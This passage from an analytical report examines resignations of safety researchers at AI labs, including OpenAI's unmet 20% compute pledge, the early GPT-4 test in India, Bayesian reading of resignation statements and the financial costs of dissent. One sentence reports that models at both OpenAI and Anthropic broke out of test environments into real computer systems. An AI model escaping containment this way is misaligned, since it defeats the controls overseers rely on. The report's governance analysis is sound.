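### What the signatures show about staff opinion

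The 97% figure shows that very few employees were willing to leave their names off the letter by Monday night. It doesn't show how many admired Altman, would have resigned, or thought that safety reviews didn't matter, since employees weren't asked about any of these. The letter combined several demands, and people who agreed with only some of them had to accept or reject the whole.

The speed of signing is also ambiguous. The count rose by almost half in a day, which is consistent with people following their colleagues. But the letter came out early in the morning in California, after some staff had been up all night, so many of the later signatories may have been asleep when it was released.

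The 2018 Maven letter was signed by only about 5% of Google's full-time staff, who were opposing their own managers. At OpenAI, much of the senior leadership signed, including Murati, so an employee who signed was siding with the people who set her pay and would probably still be her bosses if the letter succeeded. The higher signing rate at OpenAI therefore does not show that its employees cared far more about their cause, and it would have taken a secret ballot to find out what they really thought of the board's decision.

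## What safety researchers' resignations change inside and outside a lab

OpenAI's staff never had to carry out their November 2023 threat to quit, but many of its safety researchers left over the next nine months anyway. Such departures remove skilled people and objectors from a lab, and sometimes draw the attention of the press and lawmakers. One effect can be large when the other is small. The people who left OpenAI in 2024 took years of experience with them, mostly without much public notice. Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months when he quit in September 2026, but within days members of Congress were calling for emergency action on AI.

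### How departures thin out the objectors

Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 staff are dissenters, meaning people who would object if the lab broke a safety pledge. In each round of a long dispute, half of the dissenters leave and everyone else stays. The lab fills every vacancy, and one replacement in ten is a dissenter. In the first round ten dissenters leave and one arrives, so the number falls to 11. It falls to about 6 after the second round and about 3 after the third, while the lab's total headcount stays at 100.

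Replacing only some of the departing dissenters with new ones slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If half of the replacements were dissenters, the number of dissenters at the lab would still fall from 20 to 15 and then to about 11. The number holds steady only if every dissenter who leaves is replaced by another, and a lab that is dropping its pledges will struggle to recruit them.

Growth makes the result less clear. If the lab with 11 dissenters hired another 100 people at the same one-in-ten rate, it would have 21 dissenters, one more than at the start, but they would be about a tenth of the staff instead of a fifth. Growth would make it easier to organise a protest letter that needs a dozen names, but much harder to organise one that needs a fifth of the workforce.

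The example also assumes that the dissenters who stay don't change their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, suspects that some do. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he says that the views a company considers reasonable depend on what most people there think and on their incentives. If so, each resignation makes the remaining objectors' views seem a little less reasonable, and some may stop objecting without leaving.

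### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. That is close to the first round of the invented example, before any replacements. Those who left included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Kokotajlo was a critic who had already left, and he could not speak for everyone's reasons, but OpenAI did not dispute his numbers in the statement Goldman quotes.

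He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. He had considered leaving before the board crisis, and the removal of three safety-focused directors "sealed the deal". In his case, at least, the staff's victory in November 2023 helped drive out an objector.

The loss of skill may also have affected OpenAI's existing products. Goldman points out that researchers mainly interested in future AGI developed some of the best ways to stop current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons.

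OpenAI also closed the teams that many of the researchers who resigned had worked in. The superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, ended when Jan Leike left in May 2024. Miles Brundage, who led work on AGI readiness, left that October, and OpenAI dissolved his team too. In February 2026 it broke up a third team, mission alignment, and reassigned its members (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The team's former leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July, a few days before news that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was also leaving.

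OpenAI responds that much of the work continues elsewhere in the company. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined its board in August 2024, testified at the Musk trial in 2026 that about 200 people at the company work on safety. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he said that other teams were doing some of the superalignment and AGI readiness research. Kokotajlo said in 2024 that friends of his had moved to teams where they could work on related projects. His account makes the claim more believable because he is a critic of OpenAI, but "some" could mean most of the research or very little.

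The figure of 200 doesn't show that OpenAI has rebuilt what it lost. Kolter counted people who work on guardrails, evaluations, rules for model behaviour and investigations, while Kokotajlo counted only those concerned with AGI. OpenAI has also grown from roughly 770 people in late 2023 to about 4,500, according to a report relayed by Fortune (2026) in March, which said it planned to reach about 8,000. Kokotajlo's 30 were about 4% of the 2023 workforce, and Kolter's 200 would be a little over 4% of the 4,500, even on his much broader definition of safety work. If OpenAI reaches 8,000 without hiring more safety staff, those 200 will be 2.5% of the workforce.

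Other estimates have the same problem of definition. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. OpenAI's 200 alone would fill much of that plane.

Closing a team can also weaken internal objections, even if every member keeps doing the same research. A team leader can argue for the team's work when managers set priorities, but researchers scattered across other teams report to people with other goals. A change of leadership may have some of the same effect, because a new head of safety needs time to learn which promises the last one obtained. Still, Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate.

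The departures may have led OpenAI to add oversight at the top. It announced a safety and security committee in May 2024, the month it closed the superalignment team. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which expects him to strengthen the committee's work. Even expert directors depend on staff to tell them what is happening, and the 2023 board had found it could not rely on what the chief executive told it.

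### What turnover data can tell us

Nobody seems to have published comparable turnover figures for safety researchers, and the best data cover much broader groups. SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm, compared staff retention across the labs. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the report checked whether people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. Zeki, a company that tracks technical talent, compared hires with departures among researchers and advanced engineers (Fortune, 2026).

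| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

DeepMind comes second on one measure and last on the other. This is partly due to timing, since its ratio of hires to departures is for the third quarter of 2026 and had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. But the ratio is also a poor measure of discontent. A lab that loses 100 people a year has a ratio of 12 if it hires 1,200 and a ratio of 2 if it hires 200, although the same number of people wanted to leave.

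OpenAI's lower retention is consistent with what happened on its safety teams but doesn't confirm it. Thirty people are too few to move the company's average much, and Meta's retention was even lower without a comparable exodus of safety staff. The figures show more clearly where people go. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's report, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Its researchers attribute some of Anthropic's pull to its being "the hot new startup", so these moves don't measure how many people left over safety.

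### Leavers who build rivals

Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Huamani (2026) describes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* how Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible lab from the start. People who worry about AI risk have long disagreed about whether the executives' departure made AI development safer.

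The argument for founding a careful competitor is that it can raise standards for everyone. As GovAI notes, Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, and its main rivals soon followed. Anthropic's founders might have struggled to get OpenAI to publish one first if they had stayed there. Anthropic also gave safety-minded researchers at other labs a better outside option, which in the bargaining model makes their threats to leave more believable.

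The counterargument is that the founders added another fast competitor to the race that worried them. Coxon, who worked at both companies, wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". In his account, quoted by Calcalist, they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Employees of several labs could believe this at once, which would give them all a reason to speed up.

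Thezvi adds that many early supporters understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. One of them, Ruben Bloom, recalls employees telling him this in 2022 to justify working there. Anthropic's models later became some of the most capable in the world, and the company's defenders replied that it had never promised not to advance the frontier. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts that such talk did significantly more than the scaling policy to recruit people who cared about safety.

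Both arguments can be right, because a lab has to be near the frontier before rivals will care about its policies. The main question is how fast the others would have gone without Anthropic, and there is no good way to find out. But the extra competition has so far lasted better than the higher standards. Anthropic has since loosened its own policy, and GovAI fears that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken theirs.

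New rivals do not always keep the people who leave other labs to join them. Thinking Machines, the start-up that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, lost four of its co-founders within a year. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a report that one of them, Weng, was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

### When one person's exit makes others speak

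In his 1970 book, Hirschman worried that exit would weaken voice, and for decades East Germany seemed to confirm this. Hirschman (1993) notes that unhappy East Germans had mostly experienced trying to leave and protesting as alternatives. In 1989, however, mass emigration and demonstrations in the major cities together brought down the communist government.

Granovetter's threshold model suggests one way departures could lead to protest. A person who leaves quietly takes their discontent with them, but when thousands leave within weeks, those who stay can see how unhappy others are, and some decide that protest is now worth the risk. Too much emigration could instead weaken protest by removing the people who would organise it. *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) builds a theory of collective action around this interaction. East Germany was an unusual case,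 because its citizens could move to a larger, richer German state next door.

Resignations at a lab should encourage the remaining staff to speak up when they notice the departures, know the reasons for them and are still numerous enough to act. Most of OpenAI's departures in 2024 did not meet these conditions well. People left a few at a time, and the company's exit contracts discouraged them from explaining why. Lawmakers listened to some of those who did speak out. In August 2024, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote to the California senator behind SB 1047, an AI safety bill, that OpenAI's objections to it "do not seem in good faith". The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

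Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 met the conditions much better. His post on X, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, had more than 115 million views by the next day. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. Another current employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". Both men evidently held these views already, and Coxon's exit gave them an occasion to state them to a huge audience.

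Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had long been giving similar warnings. Coxon may have been more believable because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, though he still had equity in OpenAI. His timing was also good, because that summer both companies had admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. A single case cannot show how much each of these factors, or the replies from his colleagues, mattered.

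Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action that week, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch". But the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four session days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them.

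Local politicians were quicker to use Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, as a witness. He and representatives of some of the largest AI companies were due to appear on 5 October before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills (*The Straits Times*, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

All this put pressure on governments to regulate the industry, which is different from making Anthropic keep a pledge. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his exit gave nobody a specific breach to correct. His resignation shows that a general warning can reach a wide audience this way, but a lab's managers could agree with the warning without changing anything they do.

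### Anthropic's policy revision and the exits that didn't happen

No employee appears to have publicly resigned over Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its scaling policy, even though the company had attracted people who cared about safety and the revision dropped its commitment to pause. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, did leave that month, saying that his team constantly faced pressure to "set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). But news of his departure came about two weeks before Anthropic published the new policy. He could have seen a draft, though nothing public connects his departure to the revision.

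The staff reactions on record come from a few people who chose to comment, several of them quoted by thezvi. Drake Thomas wrote that he had felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the original policy, but he thought the new version was a substantial improvement because exact thresholds set years in advance had led Anthropic to work on the wrong things. He also admitted that many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, which he called poor judgement. Hubinger defended his earlier statements about when Anthropic would pause, saying he had meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that the company would never move them. Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the revision, argued that nobody yet knew enough to choose binding commitments wisely.

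The employees who spoke publicly are not a fair sample of Anthropic's staff. Angry employees may have kept quiet, and those who publicly support a policy have often worked on it. Staff debated internally whether the new published goals would push teams as hard as the old threat of a pause.

Anyone who objected had little to gain by leaving. No rival offered a firm promise to pause, and an employee who quit would have given up unvested equity. Anthropic was also resisting the Pentagon's demands over weapons and surveillance at the time, which probably strengthened loyalty. Staff also had warning of the change. According to Thomas, discussion of something like the new policy was widely accessible to them from January 2025, and even more staff could see near-final drafts for at least three months before its release.

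A year's notice gave employees a real chance to use voice, and the final text may be better for it. It also gave them time to get used to losing the commitment, much like the Vietnam doubters Thomson described. What staff asked for and what Anthropic changed in response are not public, so outsiders cannot tell these effects apart.

In February, Anthropic gave staff a new version of its rules on reporting violations of its scaling policy and protecting those who report them. It published the rules on 24 March. Anthropic says the new version added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. These channels could help an employee who thinks the company is breaking the policy, but they are much less useful to one who thinks the policy has become too weak, because the company can follow the weaker version without violating anything.

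## How far resignation statements show that pledges were broken

Criticism from a departing researcher does not by itself show that an AI lab broke a promise, though many readers conclude that it does. Sometimes the lab has broken one, but people also quit because they disagree with the company's strategy, no longer trust its leaders or fear the technology itself. None of six well-known statements by people who left OpenAI or Anthropic between 2024 and 2026 plainly reports a breach of a specific safety pledge. Jan Leike's comes closest, but other people supplied most of the details.

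### What makes a statement good evidence

Suppose a lab has promised to test every new model for 30 days before release, and four employees resign. The first writes that the lab tested its latest model for only nine days. The second thinks 30 days was never enough, the third no longer believes what the chief executive tells staff about testing, and the fourth thinks no test could make such models safe. Only the first has reported a broken promise. The others express disagreement over strategy, lost confidence in leaders and general alarm, and all three could be right even if the lab always tests for 30 days.

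Even a precise fact shows a breach only if it contradicts a pledge. Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. Someone with access to the records could check that claim, but it would show a breach only if OpenAI had promised to take longer. The White House commitments required companies to test their models but didn't say for how long.

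A resignation statement is also stronger evidence if its author saw the events it describes. The head of a safety team knows how much computing power the team received, but may be guessing about why managers refused to give it more. Giving up money to speak suggests that an author is sincere, but the author can still be mistaken. If a contract limited what the author could say, a lack of detail counts less against the statement.

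Confirmation can come from documents, sworn testimony or other staff. Documents written before a dispute became public are especially useful because nobody wrote them to win an argument in the press. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which OpenAI employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Such emails are good evidence of what staff were worried about at the time, but they do not by themselves show that the monitoring was inadequate.

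### How much a resignation should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a critical resignation should raise the probability that a lab broke a pledge. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab has broken a pledge. A particular researcher then resigns and criticises the lab. The outsider thinks this was 40% likely if the lab broke the pledge and 10% likely if it didn't. Out of 100 such labs, 30 would have broken the pledge, and 12 of those would have such a resignation, as would 7 of the 70 that kept it. The chance that this lab broke its pledge is therefore 12 in 19, or about 63%.

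The estimate rises because the resignation is four times as likely at a lab that broke its pledge. A statement that expresses only general alarm should leave the outsider's estimate close to 30%, because a researcher who expects AI to cause human extinction might quit even a lab that has kept every promise.

News reports can also mislead because they tend to feature the people who speak out. Suppose 20 people leave, and each has a 20% chance of publicly criticising the lab if it broke the pledge and a 5% chance if it didn't. The chance of hearing from at least one critic is about 99% if the lab broke the pledge and 64% if it didn't. Learning only that someone has spoken out therefore raises the estimated probability of a broken pledge from 30% to about 40%.

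An outsider who knows how many people left can better estimate the probability that the pledge was broken. If exactly one of the 20 spoke out, the estimate should fall to about 6%, because on average four would have spoken out if the pledge had been broken. Three critics would raise it to about 60%, and four to about 88%. These figures hold only if each person decides independently, but people who leave the same team talk to each other, and one public criticism may encourage the next.

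### Six statements compared

| Person | Names a pledge? | Reports first-hand facts? | Known cost or contractual limit | Confirmed? | Mainly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | No | Yes, about his team's computing power | Exit terms threatened vested equity | Yes, by anonymous colleagues | Disagreement over strategy, with signs of a broken promise |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | No | Few | Exit terms threatened vested equity | Partly, by later testimony about Sam Altman | Lost confidence in leaders |
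| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | No | Yes, about the closure of his team | OpenAI had said it would drop those terms | Yes, by Rosie Campbell's testimony | Disagreement over strategy |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Yes, on advertising | Few; mostly a forecast | None known | Not yet | Disagreement over strategy |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | No | Only in general terms | None known | No | General alarm |
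| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | No | Yes, about colleagues' beliefs | Gave up unvested shares | Yes, by two colleagues who stayed | General alarm |

Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", until they "finally reached a breaking point", as BTW Media quotes him. That alone is a disagreement over strategy. But he added that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (computing power), which he was in a position to know as its co-leader. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, summarises Leike's complaint as too few resources for the team and too little say over the company's work. Leike's move to Anthropic soon afterwards gave him some interest in OpenAI looking bad.

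Kokotajlo said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". This is a judgement about how its leaders will behave, so no document could prove it right or wrong, but later testimony that Altman misled directors and executives makes it seem more reasonable.

Brundage announced the closure of his AGI readiness team, and Fortune indicates that he had also run into limits on what he could publish. The team did close, and Campbell, who worked on it, later testified about the closure. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have promised to keep the team, so closing it is evidence of changed priorities rather than a broken pledge.

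Hitzig is the only one of the six who wrote about a specific promise. OpenAI had said that it would label advertisements in ChatGPT and that they would not influence its answers. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quotes her warning that the company was building an "economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", which is a prediction of a breach. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* quotes a line that comes closer to reporting one, in which she wrote that the erosion of OpenAI's principles in pursuit of engagement "may already be underway". Because she wrote "may", her essay doesn't establish whether any erosion had begun.

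Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a resignation letter in which he warned of "interconnected crises" that went well beyond AI. He also suggested that it was hard to make sure the organisation's principles guided its actions. This might refer to a pledge, but the letter contains no details that readers could check.

Coxon's widely read post contained very little new information. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly" but, as Gizmodo notes, acknowledged that he wasn't revealing hidden secrets. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had shared no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. She quotes another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, who argued that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company.

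That criticism is fair if the question is whether Anthropic broke a pledge, but Coxon did not allege that it had. He was worried about the future. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) quotes him as saying that under pressure to race, "you have to cut corners". Forlini also suggests that a statement with few details could make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they would not feel they had to prove everything first. A general warning can also lead to useful questions. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that when Coxon and other former insiders testified to the New York City Council in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk of losing control of AI was.

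### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

Leike's complaint about computing power can be checked against a public promise OpenAI had made. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Leike was pleased at the time and tweeted that 20% was "not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported.

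OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units by then, the promise was to use 20 units for superintelligence alignment over four years, even if its total later grew to 1,000.

OpenAI also set no schedule in the announcement and didn't clearly say who would get the computing power. The announcement opened by mentioning the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, so many readers assumed the team would get the whole 20%. Further down, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected "many teams to contribute".

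Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, the team's allocation never came close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. When the team asked for extra capacity between quarterly budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. One source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant equal amounts each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

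The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the November 2023 board crisis, in which Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. This could suggest that the team suffered because Sutskever, its most powerful supporter, had lost his influence. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, which could suggest that it was never a high priority. In both accounts, the team got much less than it expected.

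All six were anonymous and said they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Their accounts should also count for less than six separate pieces of evidence, because they described the same events around a team of about 25 and may have compared notes. Suppose one such account is four times as likely if OpenAI broke its pledge than if it had not, like the resignation in the first example. One account would then raise the estimate from 63% to about 87%, and six independent accounts would raise it above 99.9%. The right figure is probably much nearer 87%.

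According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, based partly on internal documents, reported that the team received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. Older chips do less work, so counting chips could overstate the team's share of computing power.

OpenAI did not comment to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike, thanking him and describing a safety approach that relied much more on testing models in development than on theoretical work to make future models safe. That view is legitimate, but the pledge was about future systems.

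In July 2024, five senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether and how it would keep the promise (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it was still upholding the promise over multiple years and had always meant it to cover safety work across the company. NDTV reported that Altman repeated this on X, referring to "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI's reply did not give a total for the computing power it had supplied so far.

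OpenAI's reply has some basis in the original text, which said that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI also changed which work counts. The 2023 announcement described the new research as additional to OpenAI's existing work on making ChatGPT safer and preventing misuse. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of its target just by continuing it.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the computing power was for. If it was for the superalignment team, OpenAI broke the promise when it closed the team after less than a year. If it was for research on superintelligence by any team, OpenAI has until July 2027 to provide it. OpenAI would have supplied at most 6% in the first three years, and would need to supply another 14% in the fourth, if the New Yorker's figure means up to 2% a year and OpenAI kept supplying that much after the team closed. If the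 promise covered all safety work, OpenAI may well have kept it, but outsiders have no figures to check.

The second reading seems closest to the text. On that reading nobody can yet prove a breach, though it is hard to believe that OpenAI was planning to deliver most of the computing power later, because it could have told the team so. Leike's statement was good evidence that something had gone wrong, but the wording of the pledge and his colleagues' accounts were needed to show what it was.

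### GPT-4's early release in India

The early release of GPT-4 in India is better confirmed. Microsoft tested the model on people in India through Bing in 2022, before OpenAI had released it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) described the test in a letter to Altman. They wrote that OpenAI's safety board had not yet approved the model, and that Microsoft denied the test had happened until a former OpenAI employee's report and questions from the press made it change its account.

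Campbell repeated the main claim under oath in May 2026, testifying that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to the summary in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026). She was working at OpenAI at the time, but it is unclear whether she saw the events herself or heard about them from colleagues. Microsoft's admission is stronger evidence because the company had a strong reason to keep denying the claim.

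It is less clear who was at fault. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays the New Yorker's finding that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the companies' joint safety board. If Microsoft did bypass the review, OpenAI's own failure would be the one Tasha McCauley described, that Altman did not tell the directors about it.

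It is also unclear whether anyone broke a public pledge. The White House commitments came a year later. But in March 2022 OpenAI had published an account of its approach to releasing models, which, according to Warren and Trahan, described risk analysis before deployment as standard practice. A release without review is hard to reconcile with that description, even if OpenAI had not explicitly promised that the board would review every release.

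Murati gave sworn evidence about a different review. According to AI Directory, she said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the safety board. McCauley described what seems to be the same incident, involving GPT-4 Turbo. But their accounts may not be independent, because Sutskever got most of the screenshots in his memo about Altman from Murati, and the directors may have learned of the incident from her.

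### Agreement from someone who stayed

Unusually, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while staying in his job at Anthropic. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

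Hubinger is a credible source on the state of this research because he runs much of it and his admission did not flatter his employer. His admission confirms Coxon's claim that people building AI sincerely fear it. His colleague Samuel Marks went further, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*).

Neither Coxon nor Hubinger reported that Anthropic had broken a promise. Coxon had written that the company was not acting responsibly, but Hubinger, in the fuller version of his reply that Stanciuc quotes, said he believed it was "trying its best". Anthropic never promised to have a solution by 2026, so the lack of one is alarming but does not break a promise.

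Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate and does not seem to depend on secret information, since someone with no access to Anthropic could have reached much the same number. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI.

His decision to stay is also weak evidence in Anthropic's favour. He had at least as much access as Coxon and shared his fears, but thought he could do more good inside the company. That makes it harder to argue that Coxon must have left because he had seen something damning. Still, salaries, shares and friendships give people who stay reasons to think well of their employer.

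### Silence and friendly farewells

Most people who leave a lab don't publish a critical statement, and how much their silence shows depends on whether they were free to speak. In the example of 20 people leaving, if none of them spoke out, the estimated probability that the lab broke its pledge would fall from 30% to about 1%, because a broken pledge would very probably have made at least one of them speak. But suppose they could lose their shares under a contract if they spoke out, so that each has only a 1% chance of doing so if the lab broke its pledge and a 0.5% chance if it didn't. Then their silence would lower the estimate only to about 28%.

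Kahn reports that before May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose vested equity for criticising the company, or even for acknowledging that the clause existed. The quiet departures from its safety teams in those years are poor evidence of whether OpenAI kept or broke its promises, because people may have stayed silent to protect their equity and may have left for better pay, new projects or a rest.

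Some people who leave quietly speak later, so a quiet departure does not show that the person was satisfied. In April 2025 Campbell and 11 other former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

Warren and Trahan observed that OpenAI employees seemed to have raised their safety concerns publicly only after a product launched. If so, a lack of public complaints before a launch should give outsiders little reassurance.

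Friendly statements can be even less informative. In 2023, Murati signed the letter demanding Altman's return. After leaving the company, she said in testimony played at the 2026 trial that he had been "creating chaos" and was sometimes deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. She may have wanted him back despite these doubts, as Campbell did.

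It can even be hard to tell whether someone chose to leave. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of Musk's AI company xAI, posted warm farewells in February 2026, but Tech Brew reports that Musk made it sound as if he had pushed them out. People who leave may write warmly because they want a reference, investment in a new company or to stay on good terms with friends. A farewell is useful evidence that a lab kept a pledge only if it is specific, for example if it describes a promised test that the writer saw the lab carry out.

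## What it costs an employee to object or leave

Many people leave AI labs without saying why, likely in part because speaking out can be expensive. An employee who resigns gives up her pay and unvested shares. One who stays and objects risks being fired, and could lose the same money at a time she did not choose. Confidentiality duties, visas and worries about the next job also make it harder to object or leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened to cancel shares that departing staff had already earned.

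### Pay and unvested shares

Most of the money at stake is in shares. At the end of 2025, The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock-based pay for the year at about $1.5 million per employee. Most staff probably received less, because very high pay for a few senior researchers raises the average.

When a lab's valuation rises, leaving costs an employee with unvested equity more, even if the lab grants no new shares. The typical OpenAI package in 2023 included about $500,000 of equity a year. By spring 2026 the company's valuation had risen roughly tenfold, so the same grant would be worth about $5 million a year, ignoring dilution (each holder's stake shrinks when a company issues new shares). An employee with one year left to vest would lose about $5 million by leaving.

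To recruit an employee, a rival lab may replace some of the unvested shares she would lose by leaving, but a charity, university or regulator almost certainly can't. Unvested equity therefore deters researchers less from moving between labs than from leaving the industry, and they would be freer to criticise the industry from outside it.

Many companies give new employees no shares until a set date, known as a cliff. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before reaching his. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI dropped its six-month cliff in December 2025 so that new staff could take risks without fearing dismissal before they owned any shares. OpenAI may have had risky research projects in mind, but the change also reduces the financial risk of objecting for new employees.

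### Shares an employee already owns

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Staff usually have to wait for a tender offer, and the company decides when to hold one and who may take part. In October 2025, Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. In some earlier sales, OpenAI had capped sales by former employees at a lower amount than sales by current ones. After CNBC reported on its rules in June 2024, OpenAI promised to treat both groups equally.

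Owning shares also gives staff a personal stake in the company's commercial success, so a safety pledge that costs the company money also costs nearly everyone who might enforce it. Suppose an engineer holds $15 million of vested shares, and keeping a pledge would delay a model and cut the company's valuation by 10%. She would lose $1.5 million even if nobody punished her. Resigning wouldn't prevent the loss, because she would still own the shares.

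Staff who have already sold shares can afford to leave. Giving up $5 million is much easier for someone with $10 million in the bank than for someone with a mortgage and no savings. Large share sales might therefore make employees more independent, and a lab that arranges such sales to keep its staff happy could end up with less control over them.

Wealth alone doesn't seem to be enough to make employees object or leave. Ilya Sutskever had billions of dollars at stake in November 2023 and signed the letter to bring Sam Altman back, while Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of what his family owned to keep his right to criticise OpenAI. An employee who plans to give her money away may also want to stay because another year's shares would fund a large donation. Nobody seems to have compared how often people object or resign before and after selling their shares, so the effect of share sales is still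 a guess.

### Secrecy, visas and the next job

An employee's duty of confidentiality covers much of the evidence that a lab has broken a safety pledge. Labs have good reasons to impose this duty, because rivals and foreign governments want their model designs, and details of a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it. An employee can safely say she is worried, but that persuades few people. If she supports her claim with internal test results, she risks dismissal or a lawsuit. The law protects some disclosures, but she may not know in advance whether it protects hers.

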